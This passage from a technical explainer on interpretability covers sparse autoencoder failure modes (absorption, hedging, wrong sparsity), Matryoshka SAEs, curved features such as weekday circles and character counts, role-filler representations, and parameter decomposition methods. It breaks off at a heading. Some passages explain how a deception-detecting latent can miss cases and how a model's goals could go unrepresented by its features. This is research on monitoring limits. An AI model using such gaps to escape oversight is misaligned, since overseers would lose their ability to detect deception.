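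Absorption doesn't explain every missed word. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) confirms that absorption grows with width and sparsity. But one type of SAE, when it had fewer than about 50 active latents, missed words because it had no latent for their first letter. The best latents for a letter covered only 9 to 70 percent of its words, and no other latent had absorbed the rest.

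### Too few latents

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that using a narrower dictionary to avoid absorption causes a different problem, which they called *hedging*. When a dictionary has too few latents for all the features, its latents also pick up pieces of other, correlated features.

Take $s$ and $w$ again, but with room for only one latent. Ideally it would represent $s$ and ignore $w$. Suppose instead that it reads and writes along a mixed direction, $\cos\theta\, s + \sin\theta\, w$. If $s$ occurs alone 30 percent of the time and with $w$ 10 percent of the time, as in one of the paper's examples, the average squared error is

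$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A latent that represents only $s$ has $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.100. The lowest error is 0.070, at an angle of about 17 degrees, where the latent's direction is roughly $0.96s + 0.29w$. Minimizing reconstruction error therefore leads to a latent that incorrectly mixes in some of $w$. In this example, adding a sparsity penalty does not change the best angle.

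Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with a single latent on two artificial features, A and B, and varied how often B occurred:

| B occurs when A is present | B occurs when A is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | A only |
| 20% | never | A, plus about a quarter as much of B |
| 20% | 10% | A, plus some B unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| 10% | 20% | A, minus some B |

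In the last two cases, an SAE with two latents learned both features correctly, so the lack of room was what caused the mixing.

In language models, the researchers had to look for hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, along with a copy that lacked the extra latents, on the same text. If an old latent had been mixing in a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should lose that feature's component. They measured how far the old directions had shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift expected by chance.

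They tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B and checked the results on Llama 3.2 1B. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but even the widest had some. In one case they added a single latent, which responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in those links. It had apparently been encoding part of the style-sheet feature.

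Absorption and hedging can therefore affect the same dictionary. SAEs with about 65,000 latents absorb first letters into latents for single words, but still have too few latents to keep every feature separate. A dictionary can be too fine for some features and too coarse for others, so changing its size will tend to make one of the two problems worse.

### The wrong number of active latents

Researchers have to choose the average number of latents active at once, as well as the size of the dictionary. They usually treat this number as a trade-off, in which fewer active latents are easier to interpret but reconstruct less accurately. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that there is a correct number, and that a lower one damages the latents.

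They made artificial data from five features, with two present on average. An SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average, and training moved it away from that solution. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, and the latents for those four each gained a positive component of that feature. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the latents gained a negative component instead.

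With 50 features and an average of 11 present at once, setting the number of active latents to 5 mixed features in every latent. Setting it to 18 also mixed features, but many latents were still correct. Errors from starting too low were harder to undo. An SAE that started at 20 and gradually came down to 11 learned the right features, while one that started at 2 and came up to 11 still had many wrong ones.

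This makes the usual way of comparing SAEs, by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, unreliable. With 5 active latents, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary containing exactly the right directions had an error of 4.88, so choosing the one with the lower error would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a pattern from the artificial data to estimate the right number of active latents for real models. Latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions, so the average similarity between latents should be lowest near the right number. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, similarity rose sharply below about 200 active latents. SAEs with about 200 active latents also did best on more than 100 classification tasks. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. The method is better at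 ruling out numbers that are far too low than at finding the exact best number, since some of the similarity curves were nearly flat over a wide range.

Probably no single number of active latents suits every latent. In the absorption study, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, well below 200. A rare letter like Z did best at the lowest setting. The two studies used different types of SAE, which may explain part of the difference. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also saw signs that 750 active latents was too many for some latents and too few for others.

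### Nesting small dictionaries inside large ones

*Matryoshka SAEs*, named after Russian nesting dolls, are an attempt to have general and specific latents in the same dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and trained five dictionaries together, consisting of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Each had to reconstruct the activation by itself. If $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal M$ is the list of five sizes, the main part of the training objective is

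$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal M} \lVert h - \hat h_m \rVert^2$$

Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short". If the S latent were inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary could not represent the S, and its error would rise. Training therefore favors keeping the S latent active, and a later latent can add what is specific to "short".

Bussmann and colleagues compared this with a standard SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents on average in both:

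| | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to detect one letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50 percent longer. Reconstruction was also slightly worse, but this is not necessarily a flaw, because absorption lets a dictionary reconstruct more with fewer active latents.

An earlier essay, *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and girls' names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent often did not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", which had latents of their own. In a standard dictionary of 25,000, the closest match activated only on variants of "she". A Matryoshka SAE of the same size had a latent whose activations correlated at 0.98 with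 those of the female-word latent in the 300-latent dictionary. The essay still found some absorption in Matryoshka SAEs, though less than in standard ones.

Nesting the dictionaries increases hedging, because the innermost one is in effect a narrow SAE and its latents mix in correlated features. In the hedging study, Chanin and colleagues noticed that absorption makes the general latent respond less when a specific feature is present, while hedging makes it respond more. They therefore gave the inner dictionaries less weight in training, so that the two errors would partly cancel out. In an artificial example with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect latents. When the specific features occurred in 2, 20 and 50 percent of the general feature's appearances, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise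 left some absorption of the rarest and some hedging of the most common.

On Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat standard SAEs and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, and absorption stayed low. One of those benchmarks now looks doubtful. It switches off the latents for one concept and checks whether only that concept's classifier gets worse. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that SAEs scored worse on it the longer they trained, and that a related benchmark also had serious problems. Bussmann and colleagues had used both benchmarks as evidence for Matryoshka SAEs.

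The evidence on absorption does not depend on those benchmarks. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) adds support from artificial data with known features. Matryoshka SAEs matched those features better than the other designs did, although a different design was best at reconstruction. So they are probably a real improvement, but they don't produce a definitive list of units. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nothing in the training ensures that separate runs will learn the same features.

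Another possible remedy, besides nesting, is to disrupt the patterns of which words occur together in the training text. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports less absorption in two models after doing this.

### Using a latent as a detector

Suppose a company wants an alarm for deception and finds a latent whose top-activating examples all involve deception. If the dictionary also has a latent for made-up citations, the deception latent might be inactive whenever the model makes up a citation. If the absorption is full, lowering the alarm's threshold would not catch these cases, because the deception latent's activation is zero. Looking at its top-activating examples would not reveal the problem either, since the missed cases are not among them.

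Hedging causes errors that depend on what else is in the text. Suppose the deception latent has the mixed direction from the earlier calculation, with 0.96 of deception and 0.29 of a correlated feature such as crime fiction. An honest crime story would then produce about 30 percent of the normal deception reading, or more if the crime feature was strong. Raising the threshold would prevent some of these false alarms but miss weaker cases of deception. If the mixed-in feature were negative, such as −0.29 of computer code, deception in code would produce a reading of 0.67 instead of 0.96 and might go undetected.

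Setting the number of active latents too low has the same kind of effect on nearly every latent in the dictionary. In the absorption study, the first-letter latents were usually right when they were active but missed many words if few latents were allowed to be active. They found most of the words when many latents were active, but also produced more false positives.

These errors also matter for controlling a model. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter Gemma 2 2B named by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on another. Even in the SAEs where this worked best, it completely changed the answer for some words and had no effect on others.

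A linear probe is often a better detector than an SAE. As Chanin and colleagues note, Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that simple probes outperformed SAEs even with very few training examples. But someone has to label those examples, which is easy for first letters and much harder for deception.

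## Weekdays and animals: features that are not separate directions

A word either starts with S or it doesn't, so a single direction can record the fact. SAEs still had trouble with first letters, and many things a network represents are less simple. When researchers describe features as directions, they usually combine three assumptions:

1. Each feature is a single number.
2. Measuring the activation along some direction gives that number.
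3. The activation is the sum of all the features, each multiplied by a direction.

If $c_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$ on input $x$, the second assumption is that $c_i(x) \approx r_i \cdot h$ for some reading direction $r_i$. The third is that

$$h \approx \sum_i c_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that the feature adds. The second assumption has held up fairly well in large language models, although some small networks break it. The other two are more doubtful.

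### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, tested the first assumption. They allow a feature to consist of several numbers, and call it *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two simpler parts in one of two ways:

- The parts are statistically independent. The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
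- The parts never occur together. A feature for dog breeds might work like this, with a separate direction for each breed.

A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift can make its coordinates independent or separate its points into groups that each lie in fewer dimensions. Points spread around a circle are an example. Knowing how far right a point is leaves only two possible heights, so the coordinates are not independent, and turning the axes doesn't change that. The points also don't fall into groups that each lie along a line.

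Real activations are too messy for a yes-or-no test, so the researchers defined two indices:

$$S(f) = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

The separability index $S$ is the minimum, over all rotations, of the information in bits that one part of a feature gives about the other. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin band. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$. The weekdays in GPT-2 small had an $S$ of 0.95 bits and an $M_\epsilon$ of 0.475, which made them a stronger candidate than most.

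The researchers found the weekdays by grouping SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and looking at the shapes that appeared. In GPT-2 small, the days, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle, in the right order. These three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a score that combined the two indices. Mistral 7B, an open model, also had circles for days and months.

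To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. They then trained a probe to find the plane in which the starting day lay on a circle. They moved the activation to another day's point on that circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

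They also moved the activation to points that don't correspond to any day, at various angles and distances from the centre. Mistral's answers suggested that it encodes the day in the angle. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" gave points shifted towards Tuesday, so the circle seems to represent continuous time rather than just seven labels.

One could still call the sine and cosine of the weekday's angle two features, like the ones in modular addition, but neither is much use alone. For example, if Monday is at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine. The interventions support treating the plane as the unit, though later layers might still read particular axes within it. The definition of irreducibility doesn't settle this either, because it depends only on the statistics of the activations, not on how the network uses them. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they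 don't know why they found so few interpretable features of this kind.

The circle alone is weak evidence of anything. GPT-2 has circles too, but it answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, about as many as guessing would give. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found a circle of months even in simple word embeddings, which learn only from how often words appear near each other. The reason is that how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. In a table of these frequencies, each row is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the main patterns in any such table are sines and cosines. Month number $i$ therefore gets coordinates proportional to

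$$\big(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi i}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi i}{12},\;\dots\big)$$

The first pair makes the circle, and the later pairs add ripples to it. The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including one that explains why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere. A model can therefore learn a circle from its training text without using it for arithmetic, so the intervention results are the important ones.

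### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) follows a curved feature in more detail, from how a model builds it to how it is used. The paper studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit.

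The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among them. Yet a linear probe also predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Someone who had used only the probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along a single direction.

Removing the six-dimensional space hurt the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break than when it was any other token. Replacing the activation's position in that space with the average position for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

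A curve helps because the model must compare the count $i$ with the line width $k$. Attention compares vectors by multiplying their entries, so if the count and the width were single numbers, a head could do little more than multiply them. For a count of 75 characters, the product is 6,000 if the width is 80 and 7,500 if it is 100, so the head would respond more strongly to the line with more room left.

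Now suppose that each character is worth 2 degrees of rotation. A head that turns one of the two vectors by 10 degrees can compute

$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (k - i - 5)\big)$$

which is highest when five characters remain. It gives 1 for the width of 80 but still gives 0.77 for the width of 100. Adding a second pair of dimensions that turns five times as fast changes the totals to 2 and −0.17, which is a much clearer signal. The real curve isn't exactly like this, but a combination of rotations at different speeds explains at most 10 percent less of the variation than the best choice of the same number of dimensions.

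Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that turn one curve to line up with the other in this way. The model uses several of these heads with different offsets, because the first head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. It then places the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular spaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

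Ten latents from a dictionary of 10 million also describe the count. Each covers a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and usually about two are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues consider the ten latents and the curve to be two descriptions of the same thing, but the curve makes the computation much easier to follow. They call the extra work of understanding many small pieces a "complexity tax".

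However, they needed the latents to find the curve. They had first tried using only probes and patching, but made no progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. Latents can therefore be useful for discovery even when they are a poor choice of basic unit.

### Why an SAE cuts up a circle

An SAE can rebuild any point on a circle of radius 1 from four latents that point right, up, left and down. At 45 degrees it needs two of them at strength 0.71, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. A latent pointing exactly at 45 degrees would reduce this to $\lambda$. With $n$ evenly spaced latents and the best possible strengths, the average penalty is

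$$\lambda\,\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

This is $1.27\lambda$ for 4 latents, $1.05\lambda$ for 8 and $1.006\lambda$ for 24. Adding latents always helps, but by less and less.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) saw this happen when they trained SAEs on a circle. (A manifold is a shape such as a curve or surface.) They worried that a large SAE might use its latents to cut common shapes into smaller pieces instead of finding rarer features.

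The formula gives a rough idea of when that would happen. With $\lambda = 0.1$, going from 8 to 24 latents lowers the loss by about 0.0003 per added latent each time the circle occurs. A latent for a missing yes-or-no feature of strength 1 lowers it by 0.9 each time that feature occurs. Adding latents to the circle therefore lowers the loss more only if the circle occurs more than about 3,000 times as often as the missing feature. Some features are probably that much more common than others.

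Michaud and colleagues modelled the general case with two power laws. The frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

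In a simulation with one curved feature and many ordinary ones, 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

Nobody knows the real values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The frequencies of latents in a few public SAEs suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, and SAEs trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions gave a $\beta$ of about 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about 4.5 times as many features.

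But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. This is probably because a latent needs a threshold to respond only to a narrow arc, and no single threshold suits both near and distant points. The weekday points in GPT-2 vary in distance, so they form a shape more like a cone than a circle. Gurnee and colleagues also found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into similar ranges, although some latents split according to line width. So the worst case looks unlikely for these features, but Michaud and colleagues left the general question open.

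SAEs can also describe shapes badly in less extreme ways. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two good ways to represent a shape. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape. In *tiling*, each latent handles its own region. They tested five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, using shapes for days, years, colours, temperature and other concepts. The SAEs mostly produced a muddled mixture of the two, which the researchers call *dilution*. Rebuilding a shape took many more latents than the shape had dimensions, and some of those latents were redundant. In the shape for years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

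This may explain part of the disagreement between SAEs trained with different random seeds. It also makes the pieces hard to reassemble. Engels and colleagues had grouped latents by direction, but latents that cover different parts of a shape need not point in similar directions. In a comparison on colours, days and temperature, Bhalla and colleagues got clearer groups by checking which latents tend to be active together or exclude each other. With this method they also found a shape that nobody had been looking for, representing degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They argue that shapes should replace directions as the basic units of interpretability, but admit that reassembling them from latents is only a workaround.

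### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Interpretability researchers have also debated a thought experiment in which the first two assumptions hold but the third fails. In it, a language model represents each of a thousand animals as a single number that it can read along a direction. But all thousand directions lie in a fifty-dimensional space whose dimensions are attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. Some circuits read the animals, for example to recall facts about elephants. Others read the attributes: one uses furriness to predict allergies, and another uses the same size direction for houses and economies.

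A version with two attributes and four animals shows the problem:

| Animal | Size | Furriness |
|---|---|---|
| Bear | 1 | 1 |
| Elephant | 1 | −1 |
| Mouse | −1 | 1 |
| Frog | −1 | −1 |

The activation for a bear is (1, 1). A circuit can read size from the first number and furriness from the second. Another circuit can detect bears by taking half the sum of the two numbers and setting negative results to zero, which gives 1 for a bear and 0 for the other three animals. Similar formulas work for the others. The network therefore has six variables (size, furriness and one for each animal), and a circuit can read each as one number along a direction.

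The bear's activation, (1, 1), equals size + furriness, and it also equals the bear direction alone. Adding all three active features gives (2, 2), which is twice too large. Halving every term fixes the total, but then the sum contains a size of ½, while the circuits that use size read 1. Similarly, an unusually large bear, at (1.5, 1), can be described as one bear plus half a unit of size, but the network uses a size of 1.5.

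A researcher can use either list, but each makes some circuits more complicated. With a dictionary of animals, facts about elephants have a simple circuit, but anything that depends on size needs a connection from each of the thousand animals. A dictionary of attributes makes size simple, but then every fact about elephants needs up to fifty connections. An SAE would probably learn the animals, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for fifty.

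One objection is that the attributes are the real units. On this view, "elephant" is just a name for a common combination of attributes, like "red cube", and the model could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit if both had exactly the same attributes. A related objection is that circuits would have no shared representation of an elephant if the model later learned a new attribute, such as the Scrabble score of an animal's name. New circuits would detect the old combination plus the Scrabble score, while old circuits would detect only the old combination.

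The reply is that the attributes aren't a good explanation just because the animals can be built from them. Every feature can also be built from neurons, and that rarely makes a circuit easy to understand. The elephant direction matters because some circuits read exactly that combination of attributes. New training could also slightly shift a separate "elephant" direction, leaving the model's old circuits reading the old one. The example can also be changed to give each animal a random label in fifty further dimensions. The animals are then more than their attributes, and the same difficulty seems to remain.

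The reply is stronger if a unit has to be something the network uses. In the earlier example of coloured eggs and cubes, the next layer used only colour and shape, so "red cube" was a poor unit. Here, some circuits use the animals and others use the attributes, so there is no reason to discard either. The objection is right about how the model stores this information, but not about how the model uses it.

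The example is hypothetical, and nobody has shown how often real models work this way, but it proves that the third assumption doesn't follow from the first two. One possible solution is to decompose the weights into circuits first, and then see which directions each circuit reads.

### Words and their roles

Sentences raise a different problem, because a sum ignores word order. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by just adding a direction for each word, it would represent "dogs chase cats" the same way. To distinguish the two, it also has to record which word fills which role.

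McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks do this by multiplication. Each word, or *filler*, has a vector $f_i$, and each position, or *role*, has a vector $r_i$. The representation of the whole is

$$h \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and $W$ and $b$ reshape the result to fit the network's activations.

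For a tiny example, leave out the verb and let "cats" be the number 2 and "dogs" the number 5. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Then:

- "Cats chase dogs" is 2 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1) = (7, −3).
- "Dogs chase cats" is 5 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1) = (7, 3).

Half the sum of the two entries gives the subject, and half the difference between the first and the second gives the object. Each entry depends on both the subject and the object.

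The whole is still a sum, so one could keep the third assumption by treating "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated features, but this takes many more features. One experiment by McCoy and colleagues used lists drawn from 300 nouns, with 12 possible roles. Treating every noun-role pair as a separate feature would take 3,600 directions, while the product needs only 312 vectors and one rule for combining them.

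The researchers tested the two accounts by fitting the equation to a network's activations while leaving out certain pairs. If each pair had its own unrelated direction, the remaining data would not help predict the missing ones. With $n$ pairs missing from an example, no method could beat assigning the leftover words to the leftover roles at random, which succeeds once in $n!$ tries on average. The fitted equation did much better than chance for almost all the networks they tested, including seven large language models. One exception was arithmetic in GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

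McCoy and colleagues studied GPT-OSS most closely, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and language. In every layer, they replaced the model's activations for the varying parts of each input with the output of the equation. With roles designed for each task, accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on average. They also edited individual pairs. Subtracting "polite" as a description of the object and adding it as a description of the subject could make the model treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 percent.

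This is good evidence that the model uses role and filler pairs, but it doesn't identify the exact roles. The researchers had to propose the roles, and a detailed set can reproduce a simpler one that the network uses. The experiments also don't show how the network builds these representations, or that it ever carries out the multiplication in the equation.

The edits also show that a word's identity is easier to locate than its role. GPT-OSS stores information about a word at that word's position and at later ones, and the main experiments edited all these positions. When the researchers edited only the activations at the word itself, they could replace one word with another almost as reliably. Changing a word's role this way worked much less well, so the model seems to store a word's identity mostly in one place but spread information about its role across the sentence.

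## Taking apart the weights of a small language model

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features in a network's activations, then look for the circuits that connect those features. Some interpretability researchers suspect that this order is backwards. In their view, the computation comes first and sometimes produces a feature in the activations. If so, a network could do things for which it has no feature.

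The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point about minds. A system represents something *explicitly* if some part of it stands for that thing, as a spreadsheet cell stands for a price, and *tacitly* if it behaves in the right way without any such part. A chess player might recall a rule to work out how a knight may move, but something must then apply that rule. If applying a rule always required recalling another, the chain would never end, so some machinery must produce the right behavior without looking up a rule. In a network, this could be a collection of circuits that together produce legal knight moves, with no direction that represents the rule.

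Even when a feature exists, it may explain little. A latent for Arabic text could depend only on the alphabet or also on grammar, and those are very different computations. Other variables may make sense only inside a computation, like a loop counter in a program, and looking at the texts on which they are active would probably not reveal what they do.

Tacit representation would be a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by checking a list of features. Bacteria act as if they had the goal of reproducing, but they do this through many separate behaviours, and no part of a bacterium represents the goal. A model could likewise pursue a goal that none of its features represents.

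This argument shows that tacit representation is possible, but not that it is common in language models. Researchers have found many explicit representations, such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The chess program AlphaZero is weak evidence about what a network's weights do, because its search is ordinary code that runs outside its neural network. People sometimes cite it as a clear case of tacit knowledge because it can prefer a move after a long search through future positions, without storing any other reason for the preference.

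### Splitting a matrix into simple pieces

If the basic units are computations, it makes sense to look for them in the weights, which carry out the computations, rather than in the activations, which are the results.

The simplest piece of a weight matrix is a *rank-one* matrix, $UV^\top$. Given an activation $h$, it produces $U(V \cdot h)$. In other words, it reads one number along the direction $V$ and writes that amount along the direction $U$. The earlier example of superposition, with three features in two dimensions, divides neatly into pieces like this. The matrix that stores the features is

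$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix} = a_1 e_1^\top + a_2 e_2^\top + a_3 e_3^\top$$

where $e_i$ reads feature $i$ and $a_i$ is the direction that stores it. When only the first feature is active, the first piece does all the work, and removing the other two changes nothing. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, could not find these three pieces. It never gives more pieces than the matrix's rank, which is two here.

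There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix, so researchers need some basis for choosing. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed that the pieces should add up to the original weights, that few should be needed for any one input, and that each should be simple. Later work made the test of "needed" stricter, which gives four demands:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
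- As few pieces as possible matter on any one input.
- Removing the other pieces on that input, fully or partly and in any combination, does not change the output.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

Without the last requirement, a researcher could call the whole network one piece. The first requirement is the main difference from transcoders. A transcoder replaces a layer with a new network that may get the same results in a different way, whereas any selection of pieces here is a possible set of weights for the original network. The same method works on both attention and MLPs.

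Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method of Braun and colleagues, recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one that computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. But each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and researchers had to guess in advance how many components an input would need. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, which is more reliable and needs less computing power. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, trains a separate function to predict which pieces matter, and tests the predictions by removing random amounts of the rest. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to transformers. It recovered the two-step circuit in a toy induction model, and applied SPD to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, about the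 sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Suppressing one or two of the resulting pieces made the model much less likely to name one athlete's sport, with little effect on the other's. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed an entire small language model. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of removals.

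### Why removing everything at once is too weak a test

Suppose piece A raises the score of the word "her" by 3 and piece B lowers it by 3. Removing A alone lowers the score by 3 and removing B alone raises it by 3, so both pieces affect the output. But removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher who removed them only together would conclude that neither matters. If a piece counts as unimportant only when it can be removed in any combination with other such pieces without changing the output, both A and B are correctly counted as important.

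The weaker test also allows a decomposition to memorise its inputs. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional vector. The natural decomposition has two pieces, one for each coordinate. For the inputs $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, another decomposition has the pieces $x_1x_1^\top$ and $x_2x_2^\top$, plus a leftover that makes them add up to the layer's weights. On $x_2$, the second piece gives the right output by itself, while the natural decomposition needs both of its pieces, so requiring few pieces favours memorisation. The same method could give every input its own piece.

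On $x_2$, the piece for $x_1$ contributes (0.6, 0) and the leftover contributes (−0.6, 0). Removing both doesn't change the output because they cancel. But removing only the leftover gives (1.2, 0.8), which is too long and points in the wrong direction, so this decomposition fails the stricter test. In principle, the test should also prevent the kind of splitting that happens in SAEs.

The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. If one set of pieces accounts for one sentence and another set accounts for a second, a network with both sets should still handle both sentences. Without this property, a researcher could explain thousands of sentences separately without explaining the model.

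### Importance values and masks

VPD gives every piece $c$ a *causal importance* $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each position in a text. A value of 0 means that removing the piece there should make no difference, and 1 means that the piece has to stay. The importance sets the range of a *mask* $m_c$, which multiplies the piece:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top$$

Here $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always has a mask of 1, while a piece with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. The network should make nearly the same predictions with $W'$ as with its original weights, whatever the values of $r_c$.

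Nobody can test every combination, so VPD uses two kinds of sample. In one, the values of $r_c$ are random. In the other, an adversary adjusts them step by step to make the predictions as wrong as possible. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12 D_{\text{adv}} + \tfrac12 D_{\text{rand}} + \frac{\beta_1}{N}\sum_c s_c + \frac{\beta_2}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c) + \beta_3 \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

The two $D$ terms measure how far the predictions move from the original ones under adversarial and random masks. $s_c$ is the sum of $g_c^p$ over the $N$ positions in a batch, with $p$ falling from 2 to 0.4 during training. By the end, $s_c$ is roughly the number of positions at which the piece matters, so the third term penalizes using many pieces. $\Delta$ is the part of the original weights that the pieces leave out. Its importance is always 0, so the adversary can keep or remove it.

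The fourth term is there because a rank-one piece can do two unrelated jobs. For example, two circuits that write to the same direction can fit into one rank-one matrix. The third term doesn't favour separating them, since one of the two pieces would be needed whenever the combined piece was. The fourth term does, because its penalty grows slightly faster than the number of positions where a piece matters. If a combined piece matters at 500 of 1,000 positions, $s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$ is about 4,480. Splitting it into two pieces that matter at 250 positions each lowers the total to about 3,990.

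Random masks are not enough because their errors tend to cancel out. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversary, an adversary could later find masks that made the predictions worse than random. But an unrestricted adversary would be too strict. Suppose the network makes no real use of 10,000 pieces, but each pushes a word's score up or down by 0.001. With random signs, the pushes typically add up to around 0.1, but an adversary that kept only the upward ones could raise the score by about 5. For evaluation, the researchers therefore make the adversary use the same values of $r_c$ on every text in a batch, so that it has to find systematic faults.

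The importance values come from another neural network, a transformer that receives the activations from every decomposed layer. Unlike the language model, it can also use later words in the text. Going by its published dimensions, it has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model. The part of the explanation that covers which pieces matter when therefore depends on a large network that nobody has explained. This does not make the pieces wrong, since the masks test the network's predictions.

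### About 200 pieces at a time

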